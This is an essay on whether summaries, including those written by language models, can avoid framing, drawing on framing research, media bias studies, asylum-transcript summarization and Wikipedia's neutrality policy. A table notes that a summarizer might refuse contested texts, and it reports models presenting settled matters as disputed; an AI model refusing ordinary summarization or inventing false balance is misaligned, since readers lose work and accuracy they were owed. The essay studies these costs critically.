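# Can a Summary Be Free of Framing? Arguments, Measurements and the Cost to Fidelity

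## What framing is, and four things "neutral" can mean

Framing means steering how people understand a matter by selecting, stressing, omitting or naming parts of it. Every sentence in a framed text can be true. If one reporter covers a rail strike by focusing on the drivers' pay and another focuses on the stranded passengers, their readers form different ideas of what the problem is and who should fix it. The issue is hard to avoid in summaries, because they have to leave out most of the original text. Language models now write many of the summaries people rely on for news, meetings, research and case files, and users commonly want these summaries to be neutral. "Neutral" can mean at least four things here, and they are not all compatible.

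Work on framing in news, and more recently in machine-written text, often starts from a definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman in *Framing* (1993). To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Salience means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. A writer can raise it by placing information early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which journalists presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy. A single sentence may serve several of these four functions, though many sentences serve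 none.

Entman considered omissions as important as inclusions, because readers can hardly evaluate a rival explanation they have never seen. He also argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey a dominant frame, if they scatter a few opposing facts through a story without making a second interpretation equally easy to find. So a summary can be framed even if every fact in it is accurate. Readers' existing beliefs partly determine what they find salient, so a frame may not influence everyone. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody.

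The sociologist Erving Goffman had earlier used "frame" for the basic principles by which people organize their experience of events. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes frames in thought, which are people's own understandings of a situation, from frames in communication, which are the words, images and emphases a speaker chooses and the kind a summarizer handles.

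### Equivalent words, different emphases

Equivalence framing means stating the same fact in different but logically equivalent words. The best-known demonstration is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). University students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between program A, which would save 200 people, and program B, which had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose program A. A second group of 155 read the same story with the same options described in terms of deaths: under program C, 400 people would die, and under program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain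 option, program C.

A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. All four have an expected outcome of 200 survivors, since a third of 600 is 200. Yet the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when "saved" became "die". Tversky and Kahneman saw this as a problem for the theory of rational choice. They compared it to the relative height of two mountains, which should not appear to reverse when the viewer moves.

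Emphasis framing means stressing different true aspects of one matter, so that the statements are not equivalent. Druckman's examples include a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a question of free speech or of public safety, and government spending on the poor, which people tend to support when they hear that it helps the poor get ahead and to oppose when they hear that it raises taxes. No rewording turns one of these versions into the other. Emphasis framing is also what researchers mostly study: Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, puts equivalence frames at about one in ten of the frames in experiments on political communication, and emphasis frames at the other nine. (Even logically equivalent wordings may tell a listener something about the speaker's own view, so the line between the two is less clean than the definitions suggest.)

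A summarizer can undo the disease problem's framing by printing both numbers, 200 survivors and 400 deaths, which adds a few words. With the Klan rally, it has to decide how much room free speech and public safety each deserve, and it can't work that out from the logic of the statements.

Framing can also be divided into lexical framing, which works through the choice of words, and informational framing, which works through the choice of facts to include or leave out. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White et al., 2019), which calls both kinds "bias", compared how Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post covered the same 100 events. Annotators marked 1,727 passages that tended to sway a reader's feelings about a main figure in the story. Of these, 1,249 (72.3%) were informational and 478 (27.7%) were lexical. Almost half of the informational ones were in quotations, where a reporter can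 let someone else give the opinion.

Fan and colleagues note that an editor can usually fix lexical bias by replacing a loaded word and keeping the meaning. Informational bias depends on context. In one of their examples, a Fox report on Democratic candidates demanding the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference added that the candidates were also collecting supporters' email addresses. That detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods. When the annotators could not agree whether a detail was background or bias, they checked whether the other two outlets had included it. Their markings overlapped little before they discussed the cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But informational bias was much more common than lexical bias, so a tool that only replaces loaded words would leave most of the marked passages unchanged.

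### What a summarizer does

Summarizers differ in how much room they have to frame. An extractive summarizer copies sentences verbatim from the source. According to the *Survey on Abstractive Text Summarization* (2024), it typically gives each sentence a "saliency score" and ranks the sentences by it. This is very close to what Entman calls selection and salience. An abstractive summarizer, such as a large language model asked for a summary, writes new sentences, so it can add lexical framing that the source never had, which an extractive summarizer cannot do. A multi-document summarizer works from several texts and, as *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) points out, has to choose content across them and handle information that may conflict.

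A paraphrase, on the common definition in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024), conveys the same meaning in different words, though some researchers accept approximately the same meaning. A paraphraser can try to keep everything, but a summarizer has to leave things out, so it must always choose which information to include as well as which words to use. It can still aim for fidelity, which means keeping as much of the source's relevant content as possible without adding or distorting anything.

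Framing in a summary matters most when someone acts on the summary. A downstream decision is a judgment made by a person or model that has read the summary instead of the source, such as an editor choosing stories from a digest or a language model ranking job applicants from condensed files. British asylum casework comes close to this. Caseworkers decide claims partly on interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, has given them a language model that summarizes the transcripts. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers who used the tool in the pilots got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction. Specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete.

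The tool became operational in April 2026. In the written answer *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), told Parliament that caseworkers must still read all the evidence, so the summary is officially an aid, not a substitute. The caseworkers interviewed in the pilot did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people who spend a third less time on a transcript are presumably relying on the summary for something. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, the campaign group Open Rights Group objected that such tools can "filter, reframe or omit facts". The pilot's specialists had checked for accuracy and missing information, but a summary can pass both checks and still be slanted.

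### Four senses of "neutral"

A summary is frame-free if it contains no frame. A summarizer is frame-preserving if it passes on the source's frame and adds none of its own, and frame-invariant if it gives the same output for differently framed accounts of the same facts. A summary is balanced if it presents competing frames in proportions set by a stated rule. Testing for frame preservation requires comparing the summary with its source, while testing for invariance requires running the summarizer at least twice, on inputs that differ only in their framing. Balance has no definite meaning until the rule is written down, so it can't be tested before then.

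A news story from September 2019 can serve to try out all four. Newspapers reported that President Trump had held back military aid to Ukraine before a July phone call with the country's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, a paper on training models to write neutral news summaries, print these three headlines:

| Leaning | Outlet | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Washington Post | "Trump ordered hold on military aid days before calling Ukrainian president, officials say" |
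| Right | Fox News | "Trump administration claims Ukraine aid was stalled over corruption concerns, decries media 'frenzy'" |
| Center | Wall Street Journal | "Trump Put Hold on Military Aid Ahead of Phone Call With Ukraine's President" |

Lee and colleagues find informational framing in the Fox headline because "corruption concerns" is speculative and the complaint about the media is a side matter. They find lexical framing in "stalled", which they consider more negative in connotation than "hold". They also caution that outlets in the center, which here means the Journal, are not free of bias. By Entman's definition, the Journal's and the Post's headlines are framed too, because placing the hold next to the phone call suggests a cause, just as "corruption concerns" does. The same pairing appears in the headline of AllSides' *Trump Put Hold On Military Aid To Ukraine* (2019), a roundup by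 a website that presents left, right and center coverage side by side. Lee and colleagues use the AllSides editors' headlines and summaries as their model of neutral text.

An attempt at a frame-free summary might read, "In July 2019 the White House budget office told the State and Defense Departments that it was putting nearly $400 million in aid to Ukraine on hold." Nobody disputed this, and administration sources confirmed it in the report under the right-leaning headline, Fox News' *President Trump weighs in on Ukraine controversy*. But the sentence leaves out the president, the phone call and any reason for the hold, so a reader could take it for routine budgeting, an interpretation that would have suited the administration. Mentioning the call suggests the hold was leverage, while mentioning corruption suggests it was prudent. In January 2020 the auditors of the US Congress, GAO (2020),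 concluded that the budget office had broken the law by withholding about $214 million of the aid. Any summary written after that date also leans one way or the other, depending on whether it includes this finding.

Researchers who need a workable test use a weaker standard. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) count a summary as not framed if it conveys the core event without an identifiable interpretive lens. A plain statement that South African shops had sold donkey and goat meat as burgers passes, but a sentence about a "growing scandal" does not. The budget-office sentence would probably pass.

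A frame-preserving summarizer keeps each article's framing, so it doesn't have to settle the dispute about Ukraine. Given the Post's article, it might return, "Officials say President Trump had aid to Ukraine held back at least a week before a call in which he reportedly pressed its president to investigate Joe Biden's son." Given the Fox article, it might return, "The Trump administration says worries about corruption lay behind its hold on aid to Ukraine, and accuses the media of manufacturing a frenzy." Both summaries are faithful and show what each outlet reported, but a reader who sees only one of them gets one side.

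A frame-invariant summarizer has to return the same text whichever account it receives. If it sees only the headlines and may add nothing, it can state only what all three share: "The Trump administration held back aid to Ukraine." It has to omit even the word "military", because the Fox headline lacks it. The articles' opening paragraphs, as AllSides reproduces them, share enough for "The White House reportedly held back aid to Ukraine shortly before President Trump pressed its president to investigate Joe Biden's son." That sentence includes the timing but not the administration's explanation, which appears in none of the three openings. A summarizer that returned it every time would be perfectly invariant, but its output would have the frame of the Post's headline. Invariance is a relation between outputs, so it does not guarantee that any of them is free of a frame. It also requires someone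 to decide when two accounts contain the same facts, which is easy for "200 saved" and "400 die" but a matter of judgment for two newspaper articles.

A balanced summary could state the bare event and then give each party one sentence: "President Trump ordered a hold on military aid to Ukraine before a July call with its president. The administration says it was worried about corruption. Some Democrats say he wanted to pressure Ukraine into investigating Joe Biden." The AllSides editors' summary has this structure, but its sentence on the Democrats includes the phrase "dig up dirt", which is lexical framing in a text that Lee and colleagues treat as neutral. The result also depends heavily on how sentences are allotted. Trump gave another reason the same week, that he "wanted other countries to pay". If each party gets one sentence, that reason must share the administration's sentence with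 corruption or be left out. Allotting one sentence per stated motive would give the administration two sentences and the Democrats one.

### Where the senses conflict

A summarizer cannot satisfy both frame preservation and frame invariance when its sources are framed differently. Let *x* and *y* be two accounts of the same facts, let *F*(*t*) be the frame of a text *t*, and suppose *F*(*x*) ≠ *F*(*y*). If a summarizer *S* preserves frames, then *F*(*S*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) and *F*(*S*(*y*)) = *F*(*y*), so its two summaries have different frames. But if *S* is invariant, then *S*(*x*) = *S*(*y*), so the summaries have the same frame. This conflict follows from the definitions, so a more capable model will not remove it.

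Other pairs of senses conflict under narrower conditions. A frame-free summary of a framed article, by definition, does not preserve the frame. A balanced summary of the Fox headline alone would have to add the Democrats' reading from another source, which would make it unfaithful to the headline. The conflict eases if the summarizer receives all three articles together, because reproducing their mix of frames counts as balance under a rule that allots space by how many sources use each frame. That rule gives the link between the hold and the phone call, which two of the three headlines make, twice as much space as the corruption explanation. The shares might have been reversed if AllSides had picked a second conservative outlet instead of the Journal.

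A user such as the Home Office has to choose between these senses. Suppose two asylum applicants describe the same arrest and beating, one as political persecution and the other as a quarrel with the local police. A caseworker who wants to know how each applicant understands what happened needs a frame-preserving summary. An official who wants the same facts to lead to the same decision, however well the applicant tells them, has reason to ask for a frame-invariant summary.

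## Arguments that no summary can be neutral, and the replies

Journalists, philosophers and AI researchers have all argued that neutrality is impossible, but they don't all mean the same thing by "neutrality". An argument that rules out a frame-free summary may not apply to a frame-preserving or frame-invariant one.

### Omission and emphasis

The most general argument starts from the fact that a summary has to leave things out:

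1. A summary omits part of its source.
2. Omitting some things gives more emphasis to what remains.
3. Emphasizing some aspects of a matter over others is framing.
4. So every summary contains framing.

The first premise holds for nearly every summary, except perhaps one that only cuts repetitions. The second needs a qualification, because if a report spends two-thirds of its length on costs and a third on benefits, a summary that keeps those shares gives neither topic more emphasis than the report did. The third premise is the weakest, because on Entman's definition selection becomes framing only when it promotes a particular interpretation. A summary of a bus timetable that leaves out the Sunday services is selective but promotes no interpretation. In a dispute about a strike or a war, almost any fact bears on who is to blame, so including it or leaving it out helps somebody. The argument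 therefore works for contested subjects, which are also the ones where people ask for neutrality.

In *A objectividade como ritual estratégico*, the Portuguese edition of "Objectivity as Strategic Ritual", the sociologist Tuchman (1972) describes a reporter covering a rally against the war and the draft. He planned to open with the facts he considered most material, the size of the crowd and the number of draft cards torn up. He called another newspaper's story biased because it opened with a violent incident, although thousands had attended and most were peaceful. Tuchman points out that the other reporter would have replied that the violence was the most material fact.

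Neither opening is frame-free, and it's hard to think of one that would be. But a frame-preserving summarizer doesn't need one, because it only has to lead with what the story leads with, which in the second newspaper's case is the violence. A frame-invariant summarizer could open with the size of the crowd every time, provided both stories mention it. That would still be a choice of emphasis, but it would be the same for both stories.

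### The dispute over objectivity

To learn how journalists defend choices like these, Tuchman observed reporters and editors at a metropolitan daily. Besides checking facts, they presented conflicting claims, added supporting evidence, put opinions in quotation marks and placed the most important information first. She called these four procedures a ritual, meaning a routine with little bearing on its supposed purpose, and compared them to the practice of bleeding patients to cure a fever. She considered them strategic because they protected journalists from critics, angry superiors and libel suits.

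Her examples show how a writer can follow the procedures and still steer the reader. If a senator says that the United States is falling behind in missiles, and the reporter can't check this before the deadline, the reporter can get a denial from the defense secretary and print both statements. The reporter then appears to favor neither man, because it is a fact that each made his statement, even if the statement is false. But readers still don't know who is right, and the accusation may get more attention because it usually comes first, being more newsworthy than the denial. Quotation marks can also hide a reporter's opinion. One reporter who sympathized with the draft resisters knew that his editors did not, so he expressed his views entirely through quotations from the speeches, and the editors praised the story.

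Journalists found the order of information hardest to defend. A reporter can say that a quotation is someone else's opinion, but the reporter chooses the opening and can justify it only by professional "news judgment". Tuchman concluded that reporters' procedures are evidence of an attempt at objectivity but do not achieve it. A language model that attributes every opinion and quotes both parties follows much the same procedures, and has the same problem justifying its choice of first sentence.

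The press critic Jay Rosen objects to the ideal of neutrality itself. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere" to describe journalism in which reporters claim to deserve trust because they have no position. He thinks reporters should instead tell readers their perspective and show their evidence.

Defenders of objectivity have mostly replied by narrowing the claim. Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, in *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), argue that "objectivity" originally described a method of verification, since no one expected journalists to be free of bias. Martin Baron, a former executive editor of the Washington Post, argued in 2023 that people want objective judges and doctors and should want objective journalists too, but he denied that objectivity means neutrality or giving both sides equal treatment. The historian of science Galison describes objectivity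 in journalism as a moral task as well as one of getting knowledge right, which may explain why the dispute has persisted.

The narrower claim is much easier to defend. Two reporters using a sound method should be able to agree on how many people attended the rally. But the method doesn't determine whether the crowd or the violence belongs in the first sentence, so this kind of objectivity can help make a summary faithful, but it can't make one free of framing.

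### No neutral midpoint

Another argument is that a text can't become neutral by taking a position between left and right, because every point between them is also a political position, held by moderates. By the same argument, saying nothing isn't neutral either, because silence leaves the stronger side with its advantage.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) build on this argument in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They add that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so anyone who defends it has already taken a position. They also think nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, whether neutrality depends on consequences, which are too uncertain to judge, or on intentions, which nobody can fully know.

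They also give practical reasons. Language models learn from people's writing and ratings, and both contain those people's biases, which are occasionally deliberate. Models also produce their answers partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average may still lean to one side in a particular answer.

The argument about the center works against a summary that proposes a compromise. If one party wants a tax of 10% and the other wants none, a text recommending 5% takes a third position. But a summary can report what each party wants without recommending anything. The argument about silence assumes that a neutral text must not help anyone, which would rule out most true statements, since most of them help someone. Fisher and colleagues themselves quote the philosopher John Rawls, who required that the state do nothing *intended* to favor one comprehensive view of life over another. On that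 reading, a summary can report a fact that helps one side without being partisan.

Their point about verification is weaker against frame-invariance, since a tester only has to compare summaries and doesn't need to know intentions or consequences. But a model may return different summaries for identical inputs, so the tester has to repeat each run and check whether summaries of different accounts differ more than repeated summaries of the same account.

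Some evidence also bears on whether models have a stable midpoint of their own. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier on the supporting and opposing passages, then used it to place the neutral passages between the two. The neutral passages' position shifted with the language of the prompt. Systematic variation made up only 12% of the total, and of that, language accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. The other 88% of the total came from differences between the ten prompts within each combination of model, language and topic, and this variation remained when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' output.

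Those prompts varied in genre and in the aspect of a topic they asked about, as well as in wording, so some of this spread is expected. The classifier also agreed only moderately with human raters on individual passages. Still, a user who asks for "neutral" text can't assume that the same request in another language or phrasing will produce text at the same point between the two sides. This makes a model's "neutral" output a poor standard of neutrality, though it doesn't prove that no midpoint exists.

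Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how the two sides receive a text rather than by a midpoint within it. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. They first keep only those answers where no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among these, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. They call this "maximum equal approval". Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as neutral.

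In one study, 7,434 Americans rated model answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. The answers that came out as neutral most often had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging the trade-offs. Participants' approval of these answers differed between the sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. So people who disagree strongly about abortion can largely agree on what a fair answer about it looks like.

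Approval from both sides is a good reply to the claim that a neutral answer must please nobody, but it is a standard for balance, not for freedom from framing. Both sides might approve of an answer that leaves out a third position or relies on an assumption they share. The researchers also had to decide who the sides were before they could measure approval.

### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, and they propose eight ways to do so. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The table applies each of the eight approaches to a summarizer.

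| Approximation | What it would mean for a summarizer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It declines to summarize contested texts | The reader gets nothing, and refusing only one side's texts is itself biased |
| Avoidance | It gives related background and leaves out the dispute | The reader may be confused, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable viewpoint | Summaries get longer, someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak claims can look as credible as strong ones |
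| Output transparency | It labels the slant of each summary | The slanted text still reaches the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives every reader the same summary | It can't adapt to a reader's needs, and the shared summary may be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each reader's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| System transparency | Its developer publishes its known biases | Readers who know about a bias can still be influenced by it |
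| Neutrality through diversity | Readers choose among summarizers with different biases | Comparing them takes effort, and contradictory summaries may confuse people |

Uniform neutrality comes closest to frame-invariance. Fisher and colleagues write it as *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), where *M* is the model, *x* is the request, and *K* and *L* are two sets of background information, for example about a liberal and a conservative user. They rate it useful, safe, clear and fair, and say it fails only on the user's control over the answer. But in their definition the background varies and the request stays fixed, while in frame-invariance the account given to the summarizer varies. A model could therefore meet their definition by giving every user the same summary of each article, and still summarize the Fox article about Ukraine very differently from the Post article.

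Reasonable pluralism is a form of balance that would be useful for many news summaries, but it requires deciding which questions are open. Fisher and colleagues tested models on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought needed no balancing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, presented several viewpoints in about 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o did so in about 35%. These figures are rough because GPT-4o also labeled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement. A summarizer that did the same could make a settled matter look disputed.

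Raz's point holds even if perfect neutrality doesn't exist, because two texts can be compared without a perfect one. For example, "The administration put the aid on hold" is less loaded than "the administration choked off the aid". The comparison is harder when texts differ in several ways. One summary may use milder words but leave out one side's main argument, while another includes the argument but uses harsher words. To say which is more neutral, somebody has to decide how much word choice matters relative to omissions.

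### No neutral words

A writer who describes an event has to call it something. For some events, every available name implies a judgment on the point in dispute, so no description of those events can be neutral.

*A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) recounts a recent dispute over Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide". The article defined its subject, in Wikipedia's own voice, as the intentional and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people in Gaza by Israel. In November 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said on CNN that the article fell short of the encyclopedia's standards of neutrality. He proposed saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected the characterization of Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide." Other editors, who had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence, were angry. One told him to show his homework and argue his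 position like anyone else.

Wales was relying on a rule from an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, that editors should assert facts, including facts about opinions, but not the opinions themselves. Under that rule, an editor could write "this court called it genocide", which anyone can check, but not "this is genocide", which is a contested judgment. In 2026 the policy still includes the sentence "Wikipedia aims to describe disputes, but not engage in them", which Sanger quotes in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*.

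Attribution answers much of the argument, because a summary can report who uses which word without adopting any of them. But attribution can't remove every choice of words. The article still needs a title, and Wikipedia allows only one. Its policy accepts widely used names even when they seem to pass judgment, such as "Boston Massacre". The policy also warns editors that "claimed" can suggest doubt where "said" would not. Quotation marks can too, and Tuchman noted that putting them around "New Left" questioned the group's legitimacy. In Wales's sentence, "described or rejected" also leaves out how many institutions took each position, and which ones.

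The premise is also false of many events. For example, English has a fairly plain word, "delayed", for aid that is paid out late, so a summary need not say the aid was "choked off". Where there is no such word, the argument rules out a frame-free summary, but a frame-preserving one can keep the source's term and attribute it, and a frame-invariant one can use the same term whichever account it receives. People may object that this term is slanted, but the summary would still be frame-invariant.

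### Ninety comments for, ten against

Suppose a town council asks for comments on a plan to close a street to cars, receives 90 in favor and 10 against, and wants a ten-sentence summary. The supporters give two reasons between them, cleaner air and safer crossings. The opponents give three: lost trade, longer trips for disabled residents, and more traffic on the next street. Three simple rules for dividing the ten sentences between the two sides give very different results.

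| Rule | Sentences for | Sentences against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | 5 | 5 |
| Space in proportion to comments | 9 | 1 |
| Equal space for each distinct reason | 4 | 6 |

Under the equal rule, each opponent gets half a sentence and each supporter one-eighteenth, so an opposing comment gets nine times as much space, and a reader might think the town was evenly split. Under the proportional rule, the near-consensus is obvious, but three objections have to fit into one sentence. This problem gets worse in shorter summaries, and if the summarizer rounds to whole sentences, a 10% minority disappears from any summary of fewer than five sentences. Dividing the space by the number of reasons would give the most space here to the side with the fewest people.

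It is also not obvious how to count the comments. If 60 of the supporters had signed the same form letter, the council might count the letter as one comment, which would reduce the ratio to 31 to 10. If the opponents were the only people living on the street, their comments might deserve more weight.

One argument is that a balanced summary needs a rule for dividing its space among views, that different rules favor different people, and that there is no neutral way to choose between the rules. The last premise is hard to refute in general, but a summarizer often knows what the summary is for. For example, a council reading public comments on a plan may need the count to gauge support and the objections to fix the plan. The summary can provide both by opening with "Of 100 comments, 90 supported the plan and 10 opposed it" and then dividing the remaining space among the reasons people gave.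 The summarizer still has to make choices, but readers no longer have to guess how many people hold a view from the space it gets.

Stray and colleagues chose equality, and acknowledge in a footnote that one might prefer approval in proportion to the number of people on each side. Wikipedia chose proportion. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) describes the neutrality policy as one of the encyclopedia's five foundational pillars, and quotes its instruction to give points of view "due weight for their prominence". What counts is prominence in reliable published sources, not among Wikipedia's editors or the general public. Editors are generally supposed to leave out the views of tiny minorities, except in articles about those views. For the street plan, this rule would set aside the count of comments and follow the published coverage. (Researchers have since asked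 language models to apply the policy.)

For questions of fact, proportional coverage has an advantage over equal coverage. An article that gave equal space to a round and a flat Earth would mislead its readers, which is the "both-sidesism" that Fisher and colleagues warn about. Disputes over values are harder, because the number of people or sources behind a view doesn't show that it is right.

In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia's other co-founder, Larry Sanger, argues that too much is decided in advance under the current rule. The rule covers "all the significant views that have been published by reliable sources on a topic", but people with different worldviews disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable. His own last draft, from January 2002, required articles to represent all sides of a dispute fairly without implying that any was correct.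 He thinks the present version favors a secular, academic and progressive establishment.

More usefully, Sanger argues that neutrality is always relative to a range of views. An American encyclopedia can treat gun ownership as a constitutional right and still be neutral about which restrictions are appropriate, but the same text would look biased in a British one. His own proposal also depends on a range, because he accepts that Wikipedia can't include every crank. Somebody still has to decide which views to include, though he would include a much wider range. A summary can be balanced relative to a stated range of views and a stated rule for dividing space among them, which is all that "balanced" requires here. The 90-to-10 case refutes only the stronger claim that some division of space favors nobody.

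The same case does cause some trouble for frame preservation. In a single article, the author has already decided how much space each side gets, and the summarizer can keep those proportions. Nobody has made that decision for 100 separate comments, so a summarizer meant to preserve their frames has to choose between preserving how often each frame appears and preserving the full range of frames.

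## What a frame tells the reader, and what is lost when it is removed

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that 15% of the people who receive a new treatment die within five years. She could have said that 85% survive. If doctors tend to mention deaths when a treatment does worse than the usual one, her choice of figure gives the patient a reason to ask about the alternatives. A summarizer can remove the framing by giving both figures, but the patient may then lose that clue.

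The psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call this information leakage. Two statements are logically equivalent if each entails the other. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker uses. The doctor's two sentences are logically equivalent but may not be information equivalent.

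Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality*, a 2008 chapter, that listeners can draw different inferences from equivalent statements, because a speaker cannot put a bare fact directly into a listener's head. The listener knows that the speaker said "15% die", and that event is not equivalent to the speaker's saying "85% survive", even though whatever follows from one statement follows from the other.

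The rest is Bayes' rule. Let *C* be a background condition that matters to the listener, and suppose speakers use wording A more often when *C* holds than when it doesn't. Then hearing A makes *C* more probable than hearing the alternative, B, does. Take a glass that is now at the halfway mark, and let *C* be that it was full a moment ago. Suppose people say "half empty" 70% of the time when *C* holds and 30% of the time when it doesn't, and otherwise say "half full". A listener who starts out undecided should reason:

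P(*C* | "half empty") = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

"Half full" would have lowered her estimate from 50% to 30%, but the summary "the glass contains 50% of its capacity" leaves it unchanged.

### Do people really choose words this way?

Those percentages are invented, but Sher and McKenzie found something similar with dice. Each participant rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, so they would expect about five blacks, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so unexpected results were common. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the participants whose die had one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the color that had exceeded its reference point, the level they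 had reason to expect.

With these rates and an even prior, a listener who hears "black came up three out of six times" should put the chance that black was the minority color at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%.

Listeners pick up such clues without much thought. In another experiment, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, and were then asked to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on a marked spot. Both cups fit either description, but participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. The same pattern appeared with quarters and three-quarters. In questionnaires afterwards, participants showed no sign of having guessed the experiment's purpose.

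A speaker's wording can also show her opinion of what she describes. Earlier research had found that people playing supervisors gave a bigger budget to a research team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie told participants about either a brilliant team or an incompetent one, with the same success rate, and asked them to report on it to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to report the brilliant team's record in terms of successes. A supervisor who prefers the team with "30 successes" may therefore be responding sensibly to an implied recommendation.

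None of this proves that inferences cause framing effects, since people could draw the inferences but give higher ratings just because they like positive words. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 test. One group rated a basketball player who had "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and the "made" version got higher ratings. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" tended to give the typical player a lower scoring rate. A third group saw the player's full record, both made and missed, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. Their ratings differed in the same direction as the first group's, depending on which description the estimator had read, although they had not read either description themselves. So the inferences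 were enough to produce the effect. In a further experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller effect for the player but the usual effect for a medical treatment.

The evidence is weaker for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, such as the disease problem. When Sher and McKenzie gave participants full descriptions of both programs and asked them to write up the options for a committee, 81% of those who preferred the certain program described it in terms of lives saved, against 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But participants generally described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas the original problem uses the same frame for both programs. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown why a speaker's use of "saved" for both programs is a reason to choose the certain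 one.

Still, these results are a problem for any summarizer that treats "85% survive" and "15% die" as interchangeable. If it picks one at random, readers will keep drawing the usual inference, now without any basis for it. The swap may not even preserve meaning. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the account on which "75% lean" implies that ground beef is typically less lean than that. In *Meaning and framing*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2020) asks whether such reference-point information is part of a sentence's meaning or only something listeners infer from its use. If it is part of the meaning, a summarizer that changes "75% lean" to "25% fat" has misreported its source. If listeners only infer it, the summary is literally faithful but still leaves the reader knowing less, or believing something else.

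### Is it irrational to respond to a frame?

The usual argument for removing frames relies on description invariance, the principle that merely redescribing something should not change how a rational person judges it. If the principle always holds, removing a frame takes away nothing readers should have used in their judgment.

In a later article, *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) argues that the principle needs exceptions for people who don't know everything. A student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same man can admire Cicero's speeches and dislike Tully's without being irrational. A customer who has tried on a yellow dress has no such excuse if she thinks it fits better once the shop assistant calls it "the Givenchy one", because knowing the brand gives her no new information about the fit.

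Fisher's final version of the principle allows a person to judge two descriptions differently if she thinks they could apply to different things, or to the same thing in different contexts, provided that the difference would justify the different judgments. The first exception covers people who read "made 40% of his shots" as "made at least 40%" and "missed 60%" as "missed at least 60%", since the first player could then be better than the second. Fisher notes experiments in which such readings did not explain the whole effect. The second exception covers information leakage. The patient who hears "15% die" may reasonably suspect that other treatments do better, even if she takes the figure to be exact.

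Tversky and Kahneman proposed a different test. If a person who sees both versions together agrees that they describe the same problem, she should have given the same answer to each. Fisher doubts that this settles the matter, because seeing two versions side by side can change how someone reads each. People also may not want to be consistent. In one experiment that McKenzie and colleagues report, just over half of participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to let a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick" influence her. Reading arguments for or against this made no significant difference. In another, 45% of participants rated the same ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". When these people later saw the two descriptions together, they on average considered their different ratings slightly reasonable.

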